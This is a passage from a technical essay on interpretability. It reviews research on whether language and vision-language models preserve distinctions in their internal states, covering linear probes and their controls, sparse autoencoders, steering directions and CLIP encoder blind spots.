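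In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues measured the difference between the states for two rows of ones, one a digit longer than the other. The difference shrank almost to the limit of machine precision at around 50 digits. When the earlier digits varied, the states took longer to converge. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. Nikolaou and colleagues would probably have missed such cases, because their searches used ordinary text and code. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distance between states for text and code of this kind rose with prompt length at first and then levelled off.

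Gemini also did better with a hint that the digit was not necessarily a one. The hint is part of the prompt, so it changes the last-token state too, and the improvement doesn't show that an instruction can restore a lost distinction.

Those experiments used long-outdated models, but newer ones still have trouble with repetition. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of two symbols and lists of measurements. All of them made errors on a substantial share of the inputs, and their accuracy on longer inputs often fell well below 50%. The researchers also built strings of 1,000 symbols by repeating a short block and randomly changing some of the symbols. The more blocks remained intact, the worse the models copied. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) also reports that frontier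 models copy random strings accurately but fail on repetitive ones.

Wen and colleagues suggest a different cause from collapse. They think models mix two methods of copying. One is to keep track of position in the string. The other is to find where the last few symbols appeared before and copy whatever came next, which goes wrong when the same few symbols appear in many places. In a small model they trained, attention went partly to the wrong places at regular intervals. They changed how models encode position, giving each token a row and a column so that a symbol and its copy share a column. One-layer models with this change copied strings up to 1,000 times longer than any they had trained on. So the main problem seems to be finding the right token. But Wen and colleagues didn't measure how close the states for similar strings were, so collapse may also contribute.

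Recent work on counting also finds that a model's internal states can contain the correct count when its answer is wrong. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how often "apple" appeared in a list of ten. Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14, but a linear probe could read the correct count from their last-token states with high accuracy. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, also recovered counts almost perfectly from models that answered wrongly, and attributes the errors to the step that turns states into digits.

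Venkatesh's probe may have detected the prompt's length rather than the word count, because each extra word also made the prompt one token longer. Even so, the states were clearly distinct, so collapse can't explain these errors. But the lists used for the probe had at most 15 words, far fewer than the 50 or so digits at which Gemma's states nearly merged, so the result doesn't show what happens in long lists.

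### Categories and typicality

Two states can be far apart even when their arrangement has little to do with what people mean. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with data from three classic psychology studies of the 1970s. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, and include ratings of how typical each item is of its category. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

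To test category boundaries, the researchers grouped each model's vectors for the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored how well the clusters matched the human categories by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a match no better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for static embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the first layer, and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Every model did better than chance. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times its size.

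The match was much weaker within categories. Shani and colleagues ranked items by the cosine similarity between each item's vector and the vector for its category's name, then compared this ranking with people's typicality ratings. For static embeddings, the rank correlation was 0.38 in the best BERT model, but below 0.15 in most decoder-only models. Chipped and whole cups belong to the same category, so a model that groups cups together may still be little help in distinguishing chipped cups from whole ones.

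Shani and colleagues also asked how efficiently the groupings compress the items. They started from the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data X into a shorter description Z while keeping what matters for some other variable Y. It minimizes

I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another, and β sets how much Y matters. The psychology data have no natural Y, so the researchers replaced the second term with a measure of how spread out each group is:

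L = I(X;C) + β × distortion

C is the group an item belongs to, and distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. A lower L is better. With eight items, putting everything in one group gives I(X;C) = 0 bits, two groups of four give 1 bit, and eight groups of one give 3 bits. Fewer groups make the first term smaller but usually increase the distortion.

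With β = 1, the models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively and lose nuance, while people keep "inefficient" concepts that are more flexible. This conclusion seems too strong, because the models' clusters had a large advantage. The researchers found them with k-means, which looks for groups with small squared distances to their centres, and distortion measures those same distances. The human categories came from people who had never seen the vectors. The clusters' lower L is therefore weak evidence that the models have lost nuance.

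The typicality result doesn't have this problem, but static embeddings are a poor test of what a model can do. The static embedding of "robin" is the same in every sentence, and a model answers questions only after many layers have combined it with its context. Shani and colleagues also tested later layers, using short prompts, and found even weaker correlations with typicality. But for each model they chose the layer that best separated the categories, and a layer that groups all the birds closely together is a poor choice for finding differences among them. The cosine is also only one way to get information from a vector, and another method might recover typicality from the same layer.

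Other tests gave results more favorable to the models. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) derived representations of concepts from LLaMA3-70B in context, and these matched human categories more clearly than static word embeddings did. They also predicted people's ratings of items on particular features, though less well on some visual ones. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) used sentence probabilities instead of vectors, comparing Italian sentences of the form "X is a type of Y" for more and less typical examples. Models picked the typical item more accurately when the gap in typicality was larger, so they are sensitive to typicality, though imperfectly. Shani and colleagues needed access to embeddings, so they couldn't test closed models that many people use, such as GPT-5 and Claude.

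### How far apart, and readable by what?

Exact loss is so rare in text that it is more useful to ask how far apart two states are and what could detect the difference. For rounding, von Strauss gives an exact threshold of m/2, where m is the smallest distance between any two states in a set of prompts. If a disturbance moves every state by less than m/2, no two states can become identical, but if it can move them by more than that, it could push the closest pair to the same midpoint.

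Rounding to steps of size δ moves each number by at most δ/2, so a state with d numbers moves by at most √d × δ/2. If m is the smallest distance between any two states, no collision can occur when δ is smaller than m/√d. Nikolaou and colleagues found a smallest final-layer distance of 0.62 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 numbers per state, so any step below about 0.0097 is safe for the prompts they tested. Larger steps may also be safe, but this bound doesn't guarantee it. Prompt length also matters. In von Strauss's tests, the hardest pairs of long prompts tended to lie closer together, relative to the number of tokens in which they differed, than the hardest pairs of short ones.

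A difference between states that survives rounding can still be hard to decode. *Rep2Text* (2025) trained decoders to reconstruct a text from a single last-token state, taken from layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. A score for word overlap with the original fell from about 0.60 for texts of 8 tokens to about 0.36 for texts of 64, though the decoders recovered the general topic much better. Injectivity implies that only one text fits each state exactly, but a decoder still has to find that text. An owner who wants to know whether cup 43 on a long list is chipped needs the kind of detail that the decoders recovered less well from longer texts. The model doesn't have to recover that detail from one vector, because it can use attention to access the entry for cup 43.

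How easily a difference can be read also depends on which of the model's vectors are examined. Gerasimov, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity*, trained classifiers to tell apart "is", "are", "was" and "were" from the vectors inside a billion-parameter model. In the later layers, the classifiers did much worse on this model's value vectors, which attention averages, than on those of a modified model whose attention heads could draw on all earlier layers. Accuracy on the modified model's value vectors was close to 100%. But the modification didn't consistently help with the main vectors that pass from layer to layer, and sometimes made the four words harder to separate in them.

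A language model will almost certainly have different internal states for "the white cup is chipped" and "there is a chip in the white cup", even though they mean the same thing, just as two photographs of the same cup get different vectors. A useful test therefore has to show that a specified method can tell chipped cups from whole ones however the owner words the description.

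## How does a probe show that a distinction is encoded?

The usual method is a linear probe. To find out whether the robot's model encodes chips, a researcher photographs many cups, labels each photograph "chipped" or "whole", runs the photographs through the model and records the vector z that the model computes for each one at a chosen layer. The model itself stays as it is. The researcher then looks for weights v, one for each number in z, and a constant b such that

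p = σ(v·z + b)

is close to 1 for chipped cups and close to 0 for whole ones. Here v·z is the inner product of v and z, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. The probe calls a cup chipped when p is above ½, which happens when v·z + b is positive.

The probe's score on the photographs used to fit it is almost no evidence that the distinction is encoded. If each vector holds 2,560 numbers and there are only 100 photographs, some choice of weights will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels were assigned at random. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) fitted probes for 148 concepts, such as dogs and cars, to the image classifier ResNet50, using 100 training images per concept. Every probe classified all of its training images correctly, but the probes averaged 81% on new images.

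Researchers therefore report accuracy on held-out cases. Photographs of the same cup should be all in the training set or all in the held-out set, or the probe could succeed by recognizing individual cups. With 200 held-out cups, half of them chipped, and one photograph of each, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

### Concept activation vectors

The fitted weights also define a direction. Scaled to length 1, v points roughly the way the vectors move as cups go from whole to chipped. Kim and colleagues introduced such directions in 2018 under the name concept activation vectors (CAVs), and used them to ask whether a concept affects a model's output. Let f_k(z) be the score that the rest of the model gives to output k, such as "set this cup aside". Then

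S_k = ∇f_k(z)·v

is the rate at which that score changes as z moves a little in the direction v. The TCAV score is the share of the concept's images for which S_k is positive. If the concept is irrelevant to the output, the score should be near 50%.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed this score for the concept "dog" and all 1,000 of ResNet50's outputs. It was about 70% for dog breeds and close to 50% for most other classes. At several late layers, however, the dog breeds didn't stand out, so the result depends on which layer the researcher tests. It also depends on v. If most chipped cups in the training photographs are also stained, v will mix chips with stains, and the TCAV score won't show which of the two affects the output.

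### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe is a trained model too, and a flexible one can learn a task from almost any input that identifies the cases. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For comparison, they built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. Nothing about language predicts these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define

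selectivity = task accuracy − control accuracy

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score about equally well on the real task, but the neural network could memorize almost anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, randomly switches off parts of the network during training. It didn't reliably improve selectivity.

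Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, and that this may explain the small difference in accuracy.

Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to control tasks on similar grounds. Its method replaces the classifier with a prompt. The method scored about 74% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Selectivity is probably safest for comparing different probes on the same vectors. Control tasks are still widely used, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026)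 describes them as a baseline for probing.

A simpler control is to shuffle the labels and fit the probe again, which shows what score the whole procedure can reach by luck. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) does this ten times and takes the average. Where the probe predicts a quantity instead of a category, the paper compares errors:

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the shuffled task)

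If a probe's estimates of a chip's width are off by 1 millimetre on average, and by 4 millimetres after shuffling, the error reduction is 0.75.

Shuffling all the labels also removes patterns that the researcher may want to keep. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict which ones lead the model to succeed when transplanted. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore also uses a stricter control that shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing scores 0.5. Similarly, if most of the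 chipped cups in a test are blue, the researcher would shuffle labels only among cups of the same colour.

### When the probe reads a correlated cue

Testing a probe against shuffled labels doesn't show whether it detects a real but irrelevant feature. Suppose a probe is meant to detect chipped cups, but the chipped cups are older and older cups have tea stains. A probe that detects stains instead will still do well on held-out cups, as long as they come from the same cupboard.

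Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues investigated how common this is. For each concept, they collected images that an ordinary probe had wrongly classified as containing it. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without the concept. The second probe for horses, for example, was trained without any images of horses. These second probes still averaged 74% at detecting their concepts, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. Their directions were also similar to those of the ordinary probes, with an average cosine of 0.62.

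The paper concludes that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from correlated cues. But the second probe was trained on images selected using the first, so it would probably have inherited part of the first one's direction in any case. That weakens the evidence from both the 74% figure and the cosine.

Another of their tests avoids this problem. They replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, and the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Probes trained to respond where the object is in the image started lower, at 63%, but fell only to 59%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the pasted backgrounds looked odd rather than because a cue was lost. Still, probes for cars responded to roads, and probes for buildings often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky tends to appear there.

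Held-out data should therefore differ from the training data in everything except the distinction. A test of the cup probe might use new cups, tables and lighting, and new combinations such as stained whole cups and spotless chipped ones. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) finds that linear probes fail on unseen combinations of known concepts when a representation has more concepts than dimensions. The cleanest test uses minimal pairs, such as photographs of the same cup before and after someone chips it.

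### Usable information

Accuracy ignores how confident a probe is, and it can be high simply because most of the cups are whole. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a measure that avoids both problems and makes the choice of probe explicit. Let Y be the label, X the representation and V the set of probes allowed, such as all linear ones. Define

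H_V(Y|X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over all probes f in V

where f[x](y) is the probability that the probe gives to the true label y after receiving x. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for probes that receive no input. The usable information is

I_V = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

With equal numbers of chipped and whole cups, a probe without input can only answer 50%, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit. Suppose the best probe always gives its answer a probability of 90% and is right 90% of the time. Its average cost is

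0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits

so I_V is about 0.53 bits. That is a little over half of what there is to know about whether a cup is chipped. If a probe is equally accurate but always claims to be 99% sure, its mistakes cost more, and the same calculation gives only 0.32 bits. A researcher who gets such a result should recalibrate the probe before blaming the representation, because I_V refers to the best probe in V.

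Processing can increase I_V when V is restricted, but not when V contains every possible function, because I_V then equals standard mutual information. Suppose a layer stores two numbers, each either +1 or −1, and a cup is chipped exactly when the two differ. All four combinations are equally common. A linear probe can do no better than assign a 50% probability to "chipped" every time, so it extracts 0 bits. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, the product is −1 for chipped cups and +1 for whole ones, and a linear probe extracts the full bit. Both layers encode the distinction, but a linear probe can read it only from the second. Xu and colleagues make the same point with decryption.

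### A worked example: what does the sender want?

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) combines most of these controls in one experiment on text. People who show a chatbot something they made may want recognition for the achievement or criticism. Kwon wrote 120 messages, one of each kind for 60 objects such as a birdhouse. Both messages about an object end with the same words, which present it and mention that it works. Only the openings differ. For example, the sender is proud and rarely shares anything in one, and wants to hear about the flaws in the other. Kwon used eight wordings for each wish.

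Kwon ran the messages through Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model with 36 layers, and recorded its state just before it began to reply. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of wordings and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until each pair had been the test pair once. The baseline was a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a message, not their order.

| Method, tested on unseen wordings | Accuracy |
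|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.48 |
| Probe with shuffled labels, best of ten tries | 0.56 to 0.61, depending on the layer |
| Probe at layer 6 | 0.74 |
| Probe at layer 18 | 0.94 |
| Probe at layer 24 | 1.00 |

Holding out wordings made a large difference. In a version where the wording alone revealed the answer, the probe scored 1.00 at every layer Kwon tested, including layer 6. With unseen wordings, the probe had to rely on information the model had computed from the opening, which was easier to decode at deeper layers.

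The probe might still have been detecting whether the sender asked for anything, since only senders who wanted criticism made a request. Kwon therefore wrote versions in which both kinds of sender made a request, and probes in four models scored between 0.90 and 1.00 at the depths tested, compared with 0.69 for bag of words. In another version, the sender never stated the wish but mentioned, for example, that the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio. Probe accuracy across six models was 0.87 to 0.95. Bag of words reached 0.65, so the words alone partly predicted what the sender wanted.

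The model often didn't use information that the probe could detect. When the sender wanted recognition, the model's default replies gave it only 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. Kwon then fitted a probe at layer 30 and added its direction to the model's state during the reply. The share of replies that gave recognition rose to 82% at half strength and 98% at full strength. Beyond full strength, the replies became incoherent.

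A probe could read the wish perfectly in all six models, but only three had a clear gap between reading and acting.

| Model | Wish honoured by default | After adding the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The evidence that these models encode the wish is strong but narrow. The 120 messages use only eight pairs of wordings, so the main test checks generalization to new wordings only eight times. The probe also correctly classified all 23 of the less formulaic messages Kwon tried, but Kwon wrote those too. For four of the six models, Kwon chose the steering layer and measured the effect of steering on the same messages, so those results may be slightly too high.

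The effect of the added direction is harder to interpret. When Kwon added it to messages that asked for criticism, the share of replies with feedback fell from 0.77 to 0.07 in one Qwen model, from 0.80 to 0.12 in the other, and from 0.68 to 0.42 in Llama. The direction may lead the model to treat the sender as wanting recognition, or it may simply suppress feedback. Kwon favours the first reading because the direction is nearly at right angles to one fitted on feedback in the replies. Either way, nobody could leave it on for every user. An explicit instruction did about as well, at 0.93, while a vague hint to consider what the person was looking for lowered the figure to 0.45.

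Kwon's results for a different pair of wishes, emotional support and practical help, were weaker. Probes could still predict which one the sender wanted, with an accuracy of 0.71 to 0.86, but adding the probe's direction changed the replies no more than adding random directions of the same length.

### Which layer, and what does a failed probe show?

In Kwon's experiment, the distinction was easiest to read late in the model. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found the opposite in an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 for six human chess concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). The best probes were about 85% accurate in the early layers, but by layer 15 accuracy was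 mostly between 50% and 65%. Someone who tested only layer 15 might have concluded that the model doesn't represent these concepts.

Lomasov and colleagues describe the later layers as drifting towards "alien" representations, but the decline shows only that their probes could read the ideas less easily there. The later layers have to produce a move, and they may discard an idea after using it or store it in a form that these probes miss. The early layers are close to the raw description of the board, so a probe there may itself do part of the work of recognizing an outpost. A control probe on the raw board would show how much the network adds.

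The study also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Its abstract reports a drop of 10–20%, but its results table shows drops of 1 to 12 percentage points for probes trained on ordinary chess. The study interprets this as a sign that the model relies on memorized patterns. The probes could equally have picked up patterns specific to ordinary chess, as the horse probes did with pasture.

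The most complex of the three kinds of probe, a small neural network given the vectors for the whole board description, did worst. It scored 57% to 67% on ordinary chess, while the best linear method scored 77% to 86%. The network received more information, so its low scores are probably due to the difficulty of training it on so few positions.

A successful probe is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. If a probe succeeds on new cases and the controls rule out memorization and correlated cues, the distinction is encoded at that layer, at least for cases like those tested. If it fails, the result shows only that this probe, trained on these examples, couldn't read the distinction. The distinction may still be present at another layer, at another token or in a nonlinear form, as in the example where two numbers had to be multiplied.

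A researcher can learn more from a failed probe by trying several layers and kinds of probe, and by checking whether accuracy is still rising as training examples are added. *Refit the Probe* (2026), for instance, repeats an analysis with a nonlinear probe and finds that it recovers nothing more in cases where linear probes recovered little. The researcher can also run the same procedure on a distinction of similar difficulty that the model is known to encode. If the procedure detects hairline scratches on plates but not chips on cups, the probe is less likely to be the cause of the failure. Statistical bounds can correct for some of a probe's imperfections, but a failed probe still doesn't prove that a distinction is lost.

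### Sparse autoencoders: searching without labels

A probe can only look for a distinction that someone has thought of and labelled. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a small network that turns a vector x into a much longer list of numbers z, called latents, and then tries to rebuild x from them. In one common form, its training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the latents, and λ sets how strongly to favour lists that are mostly zeros. The hope is that each latent will then respond to a single recognizable thing. People or language models inspect the inputs that activate a latent and give it a name.

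For distinctions that someone can already name, plain probes have generally done better than probes based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 classification datasets, using the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they used validation data to pick the best method from a set, once with SAE-based probes in the set and once without. Including the SAE-based probes slightly lowered the average score, and it didn't help when data was scarce, a class was rare or some labels were wrong.

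One latent shows how an SAE can mislead. It appeared to detect mentions of a living room, with an AUROC of 0.99 in English. On French translations of the same sentences, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A French-speaking owner would have found the distinction missing despite the near-perfect result in English.

A model can encode information that no single SAE latent captures. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the paper's tests for the same property. SAEs also reconstruct their input imperfectly, and Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Position* that this is one reason probes on latents do worse than probes on the original vectors.

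The latents also may not correspond to anything the model represents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial vectors from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance in the vectors, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A chip on a cup is likely to be a rare feature, so an SAE could miss it. On real language models, the researchers also tested SAEs whose main components they had kept random or close to random. These scored almost as well as fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a description predicts when a latent responds, and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts.

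Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) offer a stricter test for images in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They made pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly in one and a striped belly in the other, and checked whether the latents matched to that attribute switched on or off. This test and their method of matching latents to concepts reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones, unlike the other measures they tried. Larger SAEs matched human labels better but could respond less reliably to the changed attribute, and medium-sized SAEs gave the best compromise.

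Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results mostly concern known concepts, and that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown ones, such as whatever makes readers click on a headline. That division seems reasonable. A researcher might use an SAE to find a difference between cups that nobody had thought to label, then collect labelled examples and test for it with a plain probe.

### Changing the representation

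Researchers can test whether a model uses a distinction by adding a direction to its representation (as Kwon did), removing one, or copying part of one input's representation into another's.

If adding a direction changes the model's behaviour, the later layers can respond to that direction, but they may not normally do so. In the three models with a gap, the sender's wish was already encoded, yet the default reply often didn't reflect it. A large enough push can also move a vector far from any the model would produce on its own, so the probe's direction needs to be compared with others of the same size. Kwon tried 48 random directions on each of two models, and none separated the replies as well as the probe's direction. Random baselines don't always do worse. In Korznikov and colleagues' test of editing single facts, such as which country Paris is in, partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and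 fully trained ones 0.72.

*Refit the Probe* argues that removing a single direction isn't enough to test whether a model uses a distinction. Suppose a robot's model stores whether a cup is chipped in two separate numbers, and the probe relies on only one. If the researcher removes that number and the robot still sorts the cups correctly, it may be using the other. The researcher can check by fitting a new probe after the removal. If the new probe can still find the chips, the removal was incomplete, and the robot's unchanged behaviour doesn't show that it ignores chips.

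Copying a representation doesn't require choosing a direction. A researcher could photograph an intact cup, chip it, photograph it again from the same angle, and then replace the robot's representation of the intact cup with that of the chipped one. If the robot now sets the cup aside, the difference between the two representations was enough to change what it did. If the researcher swaps everything the later stages receive about the cup and the arm still puts it on the shelf, those stages aren't using the difference for this request.

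## Where do vision-language models lose what a person can see?

In an open VLM, researchers can run probes on the output vectors of both the vision encoder and the connector, and look for the stage at which probes can no longer detect a difference that anyone would notice. Much of this research concerns the CLIP encoder because so many VLMs use it.

### What CLIP's training rewards

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) scores how well a caption fits an image by the inner product of their vectors. Because both vectors have length 1, the score is the cosine of the angle between them.

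During training, CLIP receives a large batch of images with their captions and scores every image against every caption. The original model used batches of 32,768 pairs, according to Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) in *Is CLIP ideal?*. For image i, the loss is

loss = −log [exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ)]

where s_ij is the score of image i with caption j, and τ sets how much a difference in scores matters. A matching term compares each caption with all the images. The loss is small when the true caption scores well above every other caption in the batch.

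Suppose a photograph of a chipped cup has the caption "a white cup on a table", and the other captions in the batch describe dogs, beaches and football matches. The encoder can pick the right caption by detecting a cup and a table, and detecting the chip wouldn't help because no caption mentions it. Even if the caption included the word "chipped", detecting the chip would help much only if another caption in the batch otherwise fitted the photograph about equally well. With two equally good captions, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, and detecting the chip could bring it close to 0. But such near-duplicates are rare, which also explains Lo's finding that CLIP-style models gain so little from learning which words go together.

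CLIP's training rewards differences that people mention in captions and that separate one caption from the others in the batch, but the encoder can still keep other details. CLIP's score uses only one summary vector for the whole picture, while many VLMs take the patch vectors instead. A detail missing from the summary vector may therefore still reach the VLM.

### CLIP-blind pairs

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked for pairs of images that differ visibly but that CLIP represents almost identically. They automatically searched two large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. They called these CLIP-blind pairs.

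The researchers then inspected pairs by hand and wrote questions about the differences, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. The benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model scores a point only if it answers correctly for both pictures in a pair, so guessing scores 25% on average. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Of the VLMs tested in late 2023, all except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%, and GPT-4V scored more than 50 percentage points below people.

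We would expect a model that can't tell the two pictures apart to score below the guessing rate, because it gives the same answer for both and so gets half the questions right but none of the pairs. But a model whose encoder preserves the difference would get the same score if it always answered "left", so the low scores don't prove that the encoder lost anything.

Tong and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the questions into nine patterns, including orientation, counting, viewpoint, and state and condition. They tested ten CLIP-style models on matching pictures to short descriptions, with 15 pairs for each pattern. The models ranged from about 430 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models and more training data helped with only two patterns, "colour and appearance" and "state and condition". A model with just under a billion parameters had the best average score, 39.3%, while the largest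 model averaged 33.3%. One pair changes a pattern's score by almost 7 percentage points, so the results for individual patterns are rough.

The patterns that were hard for CLIP also tended to be hard for VLMs built on it. For LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two open VLMs with CLIP encoders, the correlation across patterns was above 0.7. But with only nine patterns, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. Some patterns may also be hard for any system, whatever its encoder.

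To improve LLaVA, Tong and colleagues mixed CLIP's patch vectors with DINOv2's in two ways. One method takes a weighted average of the vectors. The other keeps both sets and interleaves them, which doubles the number of visual tokens.

| Visual input to LLaVA | MMVP pairs correct | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| Half CLIP, half DINOv2 | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| One quarter CLIP, three quarters DINOv2 | 18.7% | 75.8 |
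| DINOv2 only | 13.4% | 68.5 |
| Both, interleaved | 16.7% | 82.8 |

Averaging the two encoders' features improved answers about visual details but made the model worse at following instructions. Interleaving the features avoided this loss in the original LLaVA. In the stronger LLaVA-1.5, interleaving raised the MMVP score only from 24.7% to 28.0%, and the instruction-following score fell from 84.7 to 82.7. Interleaving also gives the model more tokens, but adding tokens to the original LLaVA through higher resolution barely helped (its MMVP score was 6.0%), so the gain from interleaving came mainly from the second encoder.

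The later paper *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids running two encoders by adjusting CLIP's image encoder so that the similarity it gives any two images is closer to DINOv2's. A second loss term penalizes moving an image's vector far from where it started, which keeps the encoder compatible with CLIP's text encoder and with VLMs that already use CLIP.

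The adjustment improved accuracy modestly. When a linear probe was used to count objects in simple artificial scenes, accuracy rose from 41% to 50% for one version of CLIP and from 53% to 55% for a higher-resolution version. When CLIP counted by choosing the best caption, accuracy rose only from 19% to 21% for the first version and from 20% to 21% for the second. Even before the adjustment, the probes recovered much more information about number than caption choice did.

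### What the same encoder still contains

*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) tested whether CLIP's mistakes come from its image encoder. It compared CLIP with three VLMs that use the same encoder with its weights unchanged. CLIP chose the caption whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to the image's. The researchers asked each VLM whether the image showed what each caption described, and took the caption with the highest probability of "yes" as its choice.

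One of the tests, What'sUp, has photographs of the same two objects in different arrangements, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. Models again had to match both pictures in a pair correctly.

| Test, pairs correct | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 1.9% | 93.2% | 25% |
| On or under | 23.3% | 52.4% | 25% |
| MMVP | 14.0% | 36.0% | 25% |

LLaVA-1.5 receives the picture only through CLIP's encoder, so the encoder's output must have preserved the difference between left and right in nearly all these photographs, even though CLIP's own scoring did worse than guessing.

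Most of the information missing from the summary vector seems to be in the patch vectors. When Li, Koh and Du trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the summary vector, it answered 8.7% of the left/right pairs correctly, compared with 68.9% for a version trained the same way on the patches. Tong and colleagues found their pairs by comparing one vector per image, so they could have missed differences in the patches. Even at a cosine of 0.95, two vectors of length 1 are about 0.32 apart. A high cosine between two pictures is a reason to test a VLM on them, but it doesn't prove that the encoder has lost the difference.

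Li, Koh and Du tried to bring CLIP up to the level of the VLMs. After they trained it further on LLaVA's data with the image encoder frozen, it still scored 1.9% on left/right pairs, and adding captions with the directions swapped lowered the score to 1.0%. Using the patch vectors and their positions raised it to 22.3%, still below chance. Replacing the text encoder with a stronger one gave 10.7%. But when they converted the VLMs to compare images and captions by cosine, the VLMs still did better than CLIP, so cosine scoring can't be the whole problem.

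The result for left and right doesn't extend to every difference. LLaVA-1.5 still got 64% of the MMVP pairs wrong, and we don't know whether the encoder lost the difference in those pairs or the rest of the model failed to use it. A probe on the patch vectors could help settle this for a particular pair of cases, such as chipped and whole cups.

### Can a single score handle binding, position and negation?

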